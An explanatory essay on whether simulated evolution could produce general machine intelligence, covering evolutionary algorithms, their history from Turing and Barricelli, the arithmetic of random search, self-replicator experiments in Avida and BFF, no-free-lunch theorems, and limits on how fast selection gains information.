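# Could simulated evolution produce general machine intelligence, and why undirected search cannot

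## What it would mean to evolve an intelligence on a computer

Simulated evolution is a family of computing methods that imitate natural selection. A program keeps a set of candidate solutions to a problem, copies the better ones with small random changes, discards the worse ones, and repeats the cycle many times. Engineers have used these methods since the 1960s to shape airfoils, for example, and later to lay out circuits. A more ambitious proposal, about as old as the electronic computer, is that a general intelligence might emerge if evolution ran on a machine for long enough in a suitable setting. The proposal rests on one known precedent, human intelligence, which evolved without a designer. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the argument into numbered steps, which an Alignment Forum entry reproduces.

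The common objection that blind chance could never assemble a mind in any feasible time is fair when the search is blind. Whether it applies to evolution depends on how much of the evolutionary process is random, which a small example can largely show.

General machine intelligence means competence across the range of intellectual work that people do, including problems the machine has not met before. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". Most evolved programs have nothing like this range. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes how the political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each side chooses to cooperate or defect. Each strategy was a string of 70 letters. Of these, 64 gave the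 move to make after each possible history of the last three turns, and six supplied an imaginary history for the opening. There are about 10^21 such strings, but even the best can play only this game, because the letters have no meaning under other rules.

### One round of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that repeatedly copies, varies, scores and selects candidate solutions. David Fogel's *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (1994) illustrates the selection step with four strings of five binary digits, or bits. Each string's score is the square of the binary number it represents. The string 11000 represents 24 and scores 576, while the best possible string, 11111, represents 31 and scores 961. This scoring rule, called the fitness function, determines which candidates the program copies.

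Copying works like a roulette wheel on which each string owns a slice in proportion to its score. The program spins once for every place in the next population, here four times. The example comes from a textbook by David Goldberg, and a teaching page, TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, gives the outcome of the spins:

| String | Number | Score | Slice of the wheel | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
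| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% | 1 |

The next step is recombination, also called crossover. The program pairs the copies at random, cuts both strings in each pair at the same random point and swaps their tails. Cutting 01101 and 11000 after the fourth bit gives 01100 and 11001. Cutting the other pair, 11000 and 10011, after the second bit gives 11011 and 10000. The best score in the population has risen from 576 to 729, and TJHSST's *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand* records a rise in the total from 1170 to 1754.

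The last step is mutation, which flips each bit with some small probability. At the rate in this example, one in a thousand, a population of twenty bits should see a flip about once in fifty rounds. Mutation is rare but necessary. Only one of the four new strings, 01100, has a 1 in the third place, and that string now takes up just 8% of the wheel. The chance that all four of the next spins miss it is about 71%. If they do, cutting and swapping cannot bring the missing 1 back, and the population cannot do better than 11011 until a mutation restores it.

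The program then scores the new strings and repeats the process. According to Mitchell, a typical run lasts 50 to 500 rounds, or generations, and sometimes more. Two runs with different random numbers usually differ in detail, so researchers tend to report averages over many runs.

### Undirected search and cumulative selection

Undirected search tries candidates at random and makes no use of how earlier ones did. One example is solving Turing's puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits by guessing at random. The only answer is 81, so this takes about 150 guesses on average, and a wrong guess doesn't help with the next.

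Cumulative selection means keeping the better variants from each round and varying those, so that partial successes add up. David Fogel used an evolutionary algorithm to find a string of 100 bits with as many ones as possible. He started with 100 random strings, recombined pairs with probability 0.8 and flipped bits with probability 0.01, and the population soon converged on strings of all ones. There are more than 10^30 strings of that length, and a thousand generations would have examined only 100,000 of them. So few were enough because a string with 60 ones scores higher than a string with 50, leaves more copies on average, and passes most of its ones to its descendants, leaving only the rest to be found.

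Chance enters this process through variation. Mutation is undirected. In the five-bit example, a mutation of 11011 is as likely to flip the first bit, which cuts the number from 27 to 11, as the third, which makes the string perfect. Selection then favours the higher-scoring result. Fogel writes a whole generation as a single equation, x[t+1] = s(v(x[t])), where x[t] is the population at time t, v is random variation, and s is selection, the only step that depends on the scores.

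Fogel points out that adding a large constant to every score can eliminate roulette-wheel selection, s. Adding a million to each of the four scores in the table gives every string almost exactly a quarter of the wheel. Strings still mutate and recombine as before, but the population drifts in a random walk. People who call evolution a random search are describing this process, in which selection has essentially no effect.

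Cumulative selection works only if partial success raises the score. This can be pictured as a fitness landscape, which maps every possible candidate to its fitness, drawn as height. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, credits the idea to the biologist Sewall Wright, who introduced it in 1931, and remarks that most useful search methods assume some correlation in quality between neighbouring candidates. When fitness is a count of ones, the landscape slopes up to the summit from everywhere. In Turing's puzzle, if a guess scores only when it is right, the landscape is flat except for a spike at 81, so an evolutionary algorithm has no slope to climb and does no better than guessing. A route to intelligence would need simpler abilities that selection favours for their own sake and from which harder ones can be reached.

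### A designer's goal, or only survival

In all the examples so far, a person chose the goal. The same is true generally of evolutionary computation, the field that uses evolutionary algorithms to solve problems. Mitchell describes a robot that must get from the entrance of a room to the exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so a plan is a string of 200 bits. The program scores each plan by how close to the exit the robot ends up, a measure that a person had to choose.

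Artificial life is the study of simulated worlds in which programs or creatures reproduce, vary and compete. These worlds can work without a score that defines success. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, name the three features that Darwin's argument needs: variation, differential reproduction and inheritance. In a world with those features, whatever leaves more copies becomes more common, even if the world's maker never defined what counts as winning.

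To evolve intelligence with evolutionary computation, the designer has to define a score for it, and that score has to rise even for creatures only slightly more intelligent than their parents. Artificial life doesn't require anyone to define intelligence, but nothing guarantees that intelligence will help creatures reproduce. A simulated world may favor fast copying and little else, as happened in the earliest experiments.

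### Where the proposal came from

The idea of evolution inside a computer seems to have arisen independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. Turing was among the first to propose it, in a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming quotes his description of a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. Taylor and colleagues write that the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy essay".

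Turing returned to the idea in 1950, when he estimated the work needed to program a machine that could hold a conversation. He guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead and educating it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

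Turing expected his scheme to work faster than natural evolution. He wrote that "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", and that an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a mutation to fix it. So even the variation in his scheme is partly directed, which makes it a hybrid of evolution and engineering. In his own trials he taught a child machine "a few things", but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the trials to count as a success.

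Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician, ran the first substantial experiments at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where his logbook begins on 3 March 1953. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) recreates his simulated world, a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number. In every generation, each number copied itself to a cell as many places away as its own value, rightward if positive and leftward if negative, so a 5 put another 5 five cells to its right. If the copy landed where a different number had been a generation earlier, that number determined the position of a further copy. When two numbers arrived at the same cell, a collision rule determined the result, for instance destroying both or putting a mutated number, such as their sum, in the cell.

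Barricelli's simulation had no score and no task, but groups of numbers appeared that could reproduce only together. He called them symbioorganisms. Some repaired themselves after damage, some exchanged segments, and some were parasites that could copy themselves only next to a host. The physicist Freeman Dyson also lists speciation and predation in a passage on the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli* page. These biological terms describe patterns in a row of 512 integers, and it would be a mistake to infer much about minds from them.

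Barricelli's runs also stalled. According to Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life* (2014), primitive genes, often single numbers, took over the first worlds, and he typically saw only a handful of hereditary changes before the system broke down. In 1954 he limited these genes to one copy per generation and applied different collision rules in different regions. The worlds with varied rules stayed active for longer, whereas those with a single rule produced organisms but no continuing evolution.

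Barricelli later made his organisms compete at a simple game called Tac Tix. When two of them tried to reproduce into the same space, the program decoded their numbers into strategies for the game, and the winner got the space. Their play improved over the generations, but Barricelli achieved this by adding a designer's goal to a simulation that had begun without one.

In the late 1950s, R. M. Friedberg tried to have a computer improve short programs through random alterations. Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, at the aerospace company General Dynamics in San Diego, were the first to propose simulated evolution explicitly as a route to artificial intelligence. Their 1965 paper, *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, proposed evolving finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states. For each symbol it receives, such a machine outputs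 a symbol and moves to another state. Random mutation of a parent machine produces an offspring. Both are tested on the history observed so far, and the one with the higher score becomes the next parent. Their book, *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*, followed in 1966.

Lawrence Fogel held that intelligent behaviour requires the ability to predict one's environment and to turn those predictions into responses that suit a goal. He therefore presented the environment as a sequence of symbols and rewarded machines for predicting the next one. Mutation could add or delete one of a machine's states, change its starting state, or alter an output or a transition.

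The definition was broad, but the tasks were very simple. In *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, Fogel, Angeline and Fogel later reran a problem from the 1966 book in which the environment is the pattern 101110011101, repeated forever. They used 100 machines for 750 generations, and across fifty runs the best machine's accuracy climbed towards 100%. A machine with twelve states, one for each position in the pattern, can solve this problem completely. The experiment is good evidence that selection can build a predictor, but it does not show whether the same procedure would scale to a more complex environment.

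For the next two decades, most researchers in the field used evolution as a tool for optimisation. Researchers took up Barricelli's older aim again after a 1987 workshop on artificial life, whose proceedings Christopher Langton edited. They called it open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms.

### Possible, affordable, better

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are made differently. Developers start with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. They train it by gradient descent, which calculates how each parameter affects the error and changes all of them to reduce it. Much of the training material is text and other work by people. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

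A simple evolutionary algorithm learns much less from each trial. It gets one score for the whole candidate and no indication of which part to change. So someone might accept that simulated evolution could produce a general intelligence and still see no reason to try it.

Evolving general intelligence on a computer is possible in principle if variation and selection would produce it given unlimited time and memory. The main evidence that they would is human evolution, which is relevant only to the extent that a computer can reproduce whatever mattered in the natural process. A process that works in principle may still need more arithmetic than all the computers in the world could carry out. Even if the computation were feasible, evolution would be a poor choice if gradient descent or a mixture of methods reached the same result sooner on the same hardware. Turing distinguished these questions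 in 1950, when he thought that an evolutionary approach could work, but that natural selection was too slow and an experimenter's judgment would do better.

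## The arithmetic of undirected search: monkeys, Shakespeare and random programs

Guessing solves Turing's puzzle because there are only about 150 numbers to try. Texts and programs are much harder to guess. A keyboard with 30 keys can produce 30 texts of one character, 900 of two and 27,000 of three. With K keys and L characters the number is K multiplied by itself L times, or K^L. If a monkey presses keys at random, each as likely as any other, the chance that the next L keystrokes spell the target is one in K^L. Over a long stretch of typing, the target therefore turns up about once every K^L keystrokes, and the average wait for its first appearance is about the same. (A target that can overlap itself takes longer. Two heads in a row take six coin flips on average, while heads followed by tails takes four.)

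### The infinite theorem and the finite one

The infinite monkey theorem, which most writers credit to the mathematician Émile Borel or the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, holds that a monkey typing at random for unlimited time will almost certainly type the works of Shakespeare. Suppose the keyboard has K equally likely keys and the target text is L characters long. If the typing is split into separate blocks of L characters, each block misses the target with probability 1 − 1/K^L. The chance that n blocks all miss is (1 − 1/K^L)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

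Success is certain in the limit, as the theorem states, but the chance of failure stays close to 100% until n is comparable with K^L. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta (2024) considered finite resources. If M monkeys each press N keys, the chance that at least one of them types the target is about 1 − e^(−MN/K^L). They assumed 30 keys, one keystroke per second, a working life of a billion seconds (just over 30 years) and a constant population of 200,000 chimpanzees, roughly today's number. The typing continues until the heat death of the universe, which they put 10^100 years away.

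| Target | Characters | Expected keystrokes | Chance in one chimpanzee's life | Chance before heat death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 7 | 2.2 × 10^10 | 5% | almost certain |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 23 | 9.4 × 10^33 | 10^−25 | almost certain |
| *Curious George* | about 10,000 | 10^15,155 | 10^−15,146 | 6.4 × 10^−15,043 |
| Shakespeare's complete works | about 5 million | 10^7,448,366 | 10^−7,448,357 | 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254 |

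Some of these assumptions are arbitrary, but changing them makes little difference. The whole population would press about 6 × 10^112 keys before the heat death, enough to expect a given 76-character target to appear. If every chimpanzee typed a billion times faster, the limit would rise by only six characters, because each extra character multiplies the wait by 30.

### Keeping the letters that are right

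The biologist Richard Dawkins used one line of *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", to illustrate how much cumulative selection reduces the number of tries a search needs. The line has 28 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 strings of that length, so blind typing would need about 1.2 × 10^40 tries. At a billion tries per second, that would take about 4 × 10^23 years.

The easiest version to calculate keeps every correct letter and redraws the rest. A wrong letter has a 1 in 27 chance of being corrected in each round, so it takes 27 rounds on average. The program redraws all the wrong letters together, so these waits overlap. After 27 rounds about 18 of the 28 letters should be correct, and the last one is corrected after about 105 rounds on average. Blind typing takes so much longer because all 28 letters have to be correct in the same try.

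The example is flawed because the program already contains the sentence. It compares each attempt with the target letter by letter and rewards partial matches, even ones that mean nothing in English. Nobody trying to evolve an intelligence has a finished one to compare attempts with, and a program with a third of its instructions right may do nothing useful. If the weasel program rewarded only the complete line, it would again need 10^40 tries. The example is no evidence that partial solutions are useful in evolving intelligence, and even where they are, selection has limits of its own.

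### How many answers would do

The monkey analogy also makes undirected search look worse than it is, because the monkeys must type one exact string, while many different programs might be intelligent. A programmer can usually rename a variable or swap two independent steps without changing what a program does, and quite different designs might also work.

If a search draws candidates independently and a fraction p of the draws succeed, it needs 1/p draws on average to find a solution. The fraction p is the density of solutions. For a monkey typing L characters on a keyboard with K keys, p is 1/K^L, because only one string is correct. The same rule applies to programs and neural network weights, but p can be far larger for them.

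Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, give an example in which a string's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A string of letters succeeds if it contains the word "origins" anywhere. A random string of seven letters has about one chance in 8 billion of succeeding. A string of 1,000 letters has 994 places where the word could begin, which improves the odds to about one in 8 million, although there are vastly more strings of that length. The difficulty depends on how much of the string has to be right. If that amount is b bits, the density of successful strings is 2^−b and the search takes about 2^b draws.

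The density also depends on the sampling distribution, the probabilities with which the search proposes its candidates. Adami and LaBar put the odds of typing the first 30 characters of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" at one in 3 × 10^42 when all letters are equally likely. A typewriter that produced letters as often as they occur in English would improve the odds by a factor of about 46,700, to about one in 6 × 10^37. The bias has to suit the target, since a typewriter without an E could never produce the line. A language model that proposes programs also defines a sampling distribution, learned from what people have written.

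The density can even be zero, and then unlimited time does not help. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a cellular automaton (a row of cells that change state according to a fixed local rule) that can carry out any computation but cannot support non-trivial self-replication. Its moving computing elements halt when they come close to each other or reach a cell that another has marked. This isolation lets each one compute but prevents any pattern from building working copies of itself, so a search for replicators there would never succeed. If intelligence is computable, such a world could contain an intelligent program, but evolution could not start there.

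### Typing programs instead of text

A monkey typing at random is more likely to produce a given text on a computer than on a typewriter if a short program can generate that text. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) compares two ways of producing the first 2,400 digits of π on a keyboard with 50 keys. The probability of typing the digits directly is 1/50^2400, or about one in 3 × 10^4,077. A 158-character C program can print the same digits, and the chance of typing that program is about one in 3 × 10^268. This is far more likely, but the monkey still has no realistic chance of doing it.

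If someone flips a fair coin for each bit of a program, the probability of getting a particular program of l bits is 2^−l, so each extra bit halves it. The probability of a given output is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that produce it. Hutter (2007) explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the shortest of these programs dominate the sum. The calculation assumes a programming language in which no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell from the bits alone where a program ends.

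*Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) points out that most random programs are invalid or run forever. There is no general way to tell whether a program that has run for an hour will ever finish, so a search that waits for each program to finish before trying the next will eventually get stuck.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a way round this, now known as universal search or Levin search. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the procedure, which runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of l bits a fraction 2^−l of the total time. A program that runs forever therefore uses only its own small share. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it and stops if it is right.

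A simpler variant, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, numbers the programs and runs them one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth, program 3 every eighth, and so on. Every program runs, but later ones wait much longer between steps.

The bound on Levin's version follows from the share of running time each program gets. If a program of l bits solves the problem in time t, including the time to check its answer, the search finishes within about 2^l × t. For a program that is 100 bits long, or about twelve characters of ordinary computer text, and takes one second, the bound is 2^100 seconds, or about 4 × 10^22 years. A computer 10^18 times faster would reduce it to about 40,000 years. For a 20-bit program that also takes one second, the search would take at most about twelve days on the original machine.

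Levin search is optimal in the sense that the factor 2^l does not depend on the size of the problem. If the best program's running time grows with the square of the problem's size, so does the search's. But Hutter's 2007 guide describes the method as inapplicable in this form because of the huge constant factors. The method also depends on fast checking, which is a further obstacle in the case of intelligence. Multiplying two numbers is enough to check a factorisation, but testing whether a program could do the range of intellectual work that people do would take a long and varied examination, and the search would have to repeat it for a great many programs that fail.

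*The New AI* gives the general bound as the program's running time divided by its probability under the chosen distribution, which need not be 2^−l. So a good programming language, or a good guess about which instructions matter, can save a lot of time. Hutter credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which start with easier problems and reuse parts of the programs that solved them. Because these variants use earlier results to guide the search, it is no longer undirected.

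### Measuring the density of self-replicators

Nobody has measured the density of intelligent programs, but researchers have measured the density of programs that copy themselves. Much of this work uses Avida, an artificial-life system in which small programs compete for memory and processor time. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), experimenters usually start Avida with a hand-written program, partly because Avida's designers assumed that self-copying programs were too rare to find at random.

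The monkey calculation supports that assumption, but it covers only one program. The standard hand-written replicator has 15 instructions drawn from a set of 26, so it is one of about 1.7 × 10^21 possible programs of that length. Adami and LaBar estimate that a thousand processors, each testing a million programs per second, would need about 50,000 years to find it. When they tested a billion random programs of the same length, they found 58 different replicators, a density about 10^14 times higher than the calculation for a single program implies.

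Nitash C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested every possible program of eight instructions in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*. They found 914 replicators among about 209 billion programs, and none among the programs of seven instructions. For nine instructions, *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) reports 36,171 replicators among 5.43 trillion programs. The extra instruction made the number of possible programs 26 times larger, but the share that replicate rose from about one in 230 million to one in 150 million.

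Adami and LaBar also changed the sampling distribution. They counted how often each instruction occurred in their 58 replicators and generated another billion programs with the same frequencies. They found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many as before. Because the frequencies came from programs already known to replicate, the second search, unlike the first, used the results of earlier tries.

### The BFF soup and its retest

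A system called BFF seemed at first to show that random programs could do much better by interacting. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. BFF extends a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and most of the others do nothing when the program reaches them.

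In each round the system joins random pairs of programs end to end and runs each pair as a single 128-byte program. The instructions can copy bytes, so a program can rewrite itself and its partner. The system then splits each pair in half and returns the halves to the soup. The system has no fitness function, but a program that overwrites its partners with copies of itself becomes more common.

Self-replicators took over the soup in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as frequent without random mutation, so mutation was not essential. The researchers also stopped runs after 128 rounds to see how often the initial random programs already contained a successful replicator, and only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover. They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

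The researchers recognised replicators by their effect on the whole soup, which becomes much easier to compress when it fills up with copies, so they would have missed a replicator that was soon overwritten. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, reported a retest that looked for the first replicator directly. Their team included Agüera y Arcas and Versari from the original study. The new detector puts a candidate next to random bytes, runs the pair, takes the resulting copy and repeats the process five times, on several independent branches. A candidate counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive consistently.

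The team could then compare the soup with programs that never interacted at all:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
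| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup was about six times faster than uniform sampling, but it needed about 53 times as many programs as the best random sampler. The value 64 helps by making it easier to place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, so a copy lands in the right place without further adjustment.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search. The experiments support this for the first appearance of a replicator. Interaction still matters, because isolated programs cannot spread through a soup, however well they copy. The retest mainly used a BFF variant with a single copying instruction that moves the reading position automatically, but the team found very similar results in several other variants.

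The best sampler also depended on human knowledge, because the researchers chose its proportions by hand, knowing which bytes were instructions and why the number 64 was useful. That knowledge reduced the search from 29 million programs to 94,000, a larger improvement than the soup achieved. Choosing proportions would be harder for general intelligence, because nobody knows which ingredients a successful program needs or how much of each.

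### From a replicator to a mind

A BFF program has 64 bytes, or 512 bits, so the chance of typing one particular program at random is about one in 10^154. But one in 29 million uniformly random programs replicates, which is as likely as guessing about 25 bits correctly. Most of the program can be almost anything, and in the variant used for the retest, a minimal copying routine takes only four bytes. Random search succeeds here because copying is a very simple task.

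Undirected search stops working when the task is only moderately harder. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they managed to write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version. Both took over the soup when the researchers put them there, but no replicator appeared on its own in billions of executions. By contrast, in a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest replicator is important but not the only factor.

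An intelligent program would almost certainly need more than 25 bits of correct choices, though nobody knows how many more. Adami and LaBar estimate that the functional part of human DNA holds about half a billion bits, which they treat as an upper limit. The odds of getting all of them right by chance would be one in about 10^150,000,000, far worse than the monkey's odds of typing Shakespeare. This is a poor estimate for intelligence, because that DNA also encodes livers and immune systems, and a computer program might need far fewer bits. But an undirected search that tested a billion programs every second for a billion years could expect to find a program only if it needed no more than about 85 correct bits, or eleven bytes.

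The choice of programming language does not remove the difficulty. Adami and LaBar remark that replicators would be very easy to find if one instruction meant "replicate the entire sequence". Similarly, a language with an instruction for intelligent behaviour would make intelligent programs common, but only because someone had already written the difficult part.

Random search might still produce the first ancestor of an evolved intelligence. Adami and LaBar point out that evolution cannot explain the first replicator, since it cannot operate until something replicates. After that, selection can begin, and the length of the search no longer depends on the odds of typing the final program in one go.

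## What theory says selection can and cannot find

Once something replicates, selection can build on partial successes if the score reflects them. Mathematicians, computer scientists and biologists have worked out how much this helps on fitness landscapes of their own design.

### Two landscapes with the same summit

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, the simplest one that theorists study, has one parent and one child. It starts with a random string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

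Suppose the score is the number of ones, and s of the n bits are still zeros. A copy flips only one particular zero with probability (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is always more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Flipping any one of the s zeros improves the score, so each step succeeds with probability at least s/(en), and the next improvement takes at most en/s steps on average. Adding these bounds from s = n down to s = 1 gives en(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or roughly en ln n. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) has a short proof that the time is of order n log n. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more exact formula, en ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2) ln n + 0.5978, which comes to about 1,069 steps for 100 bits.

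Now suppose that the string of all ones scores 1 and every other string scores 0. The best string is the same as before, but every copy ties with its parent until one reaches it, so the algorithm accepts every copy and moves at random. It needs about 2^n steps, as random guessing would. For 100 bits that is roughly 10^30 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

A third score counts only the ones before the first zero. The strings 11101111 and 11100000 both score 3, because the bits after the fourth don't affect the score until the fourth is a one. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) gives a time of order n² for this case. Each improvement takes at most about e·n steps, which leads to the upper limits in the table.

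| Score | Average steps, 100 bits | Average steps, 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones | 1,069 | 2,510 |
| Number of ones before the first zero | at most 27,000 | at most 109,000 |
| 1 for all ones, otherwise 0 | about 10^30 | about 10^60 |

Doubling the length makes the first search a little more than twice as long and squares the length of the last.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked what happens when nobody assumes anything about the landscape. Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of scores. A search algorithm chooses each new candidate on the basis of the ones it has tried and their scores, and never tries the same one twice. After m tries it has an ordered list of m scores, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any list d,

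Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible function f from X to Y. If all functions are equally likely, every algorithm therefore has the same chance of producing any given list of scores. Any measure of performance that depends only on the list has the same average for all of them, including algorithms that make random choices.

A case with four candidates shows why. If each of the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible landscapes. Suppose a search has found that 00 scores 0 and 01 scores 1. Four landscapes fit these results. The string 11 scores 1 in two of them, and so does 10. The search therefore gains nothing by trying 11, a neighbour of the good string, rather than 10, a neighbour of the bad one. Averaged over all landscapes, a program that moves towards higher scores finds the maximum no sooner than one that moves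 towards lower ones.

This would make evolution useless only if real problems were spread evenly over all possible functions, nearly all of which are patternless. Specifying a function that gives every 100-bit string a 0 or a 1 at random would take a table with 10^30 entries. The score in a real problem comes from something far more compact, such as the laws of motion acting on a robot, and small changes to a candidate often have small effects. Wolpert and Macready themselves call it "certainly true" that the problems practitioners face are not spread evenly.

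A sharper version of the theorem states exactly when it applies. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that any shuffling of a function's scores among the candidates gives another function in the set. Shuffling the scores in the ones-counting landscape would leave a single best string but destroy the slope leading to it, so a set that contains only landscapes with slopes is not closed. Only a negligible share of possible sets is closed, and Igel and Toussaint argue that the sets relevant in practice are unlikely to be among them.

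Later papers describe more exceptions to the no-free-lunch theorems. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that, apart from a few extreme cases, the theorems do not hold for functions of real numbers. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives conditions under which searching near a good candidate beats blind search. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports restricted classes of binary functions on which groups of algorithms differ in efficiency.

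In practice, the theorem still means that an algorithm has to suit the structure of its problem. Wolpert and Macready warn that the mere existence of structure does not justify a particular algorithm. Mutation determines which candidates are neighbours, so the same task can have a smooth fitness landscape under one encoding and a patternless one under another. Someone who evolves programs therefore has to find an encoding in which small changes tend to make a program slightly better or worse.

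### How many bits a generation can gain

Even on a smooth slope, selection works only through differences in survival and reproduction, which limits its speed. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura counted the spread of a variant from a share p of a population to all of it as a gain of log₂(1/p) bits of information. For a variant that starts in one of 1,024 individuals, the gain is 10 bits. If the population doubles in each generation and half of it then dies, selection can at most double the variant's share, so the 10 bits take at least ten generations, or one per bit. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticises this measure, under which the spread of a single rare variant can count as more than one bit.

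Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995, which he restates in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, information accumulates in the long run at no more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. The limit is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen, of which two survive. The forum post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* also gives the second example. A simulation could produce a million offspring per pair, but the limit would rise only to about 19 bits, while the computation needed to test them would grow in proportion to their number.

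Worden counts only information that shows in the organism's body or behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection makes all eyes blue, the species has gained one bit. The limit covers all traits together, so he expects the brain's share to be less than one bit per generation. The past two million years of human evolution span roughly 100,000 generations of 20 years, which would cap the gain at 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Worden concludes that humans added very little design information to what the mammalian brain already contained.

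The physicist David MacKay found in 1999 that a population can gain information much faster when it reproduces sexually. In his model a genome has G bits, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good bits, as in the ones-counting landscape. The population doubles in each generation, and truncation selection keeps the fitter half. The population gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation without sex, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it.

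Without sex, children differ from their parents only through mutation. Let u be the average number of bits that flip in each child and f the share of bits that are already good. The flips spread out the children's scores, and selection turns this spread into a gain that settles at about √u per generation. But when more than half the bits are good, most flips do harm, and on average they lower the score by (2f − 1)u. The net gain, √u − (2f − 1)u, cannot exceed 1/(4(2f − 1)), which is half a bit when three quarters of the genome is good. A higher mutation rate does not raise this limit, because the harm grows in proportion to u while the benefit grows only as √u.

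Sex produces variation without that penalty, because the children of two good genomes score, on average, as well as their parents. In a random starting population of G-bit genomes, the scores have a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises its mean by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the first round gains about 0.4√G bits, or 4,000 bits for a genome of 10^8 bits. Gains stay of order √G for most of the climb, because recombination restores much of the spread that selection removes. For that genome, the whole climb takes tens of thousands of generations, compared with about 100 million without sex.

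Worden rejects the assumption that the fitness effects of good bits add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, so he argues that fitness behaves less like a sum than like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. He relies on examples like this rather than measurements, and concedes that his proof was not rigorous. The objection is strong for a new organ made of interlocking parts but weaker for many small adjustments to a working organ, and MacKay claimed only that effects add up approximately and locally. The forum post had claimed a related limit on how much genetic information selection can maintain, but an addendum reports that a simple simulation with recombination failed to reproduce that limit.

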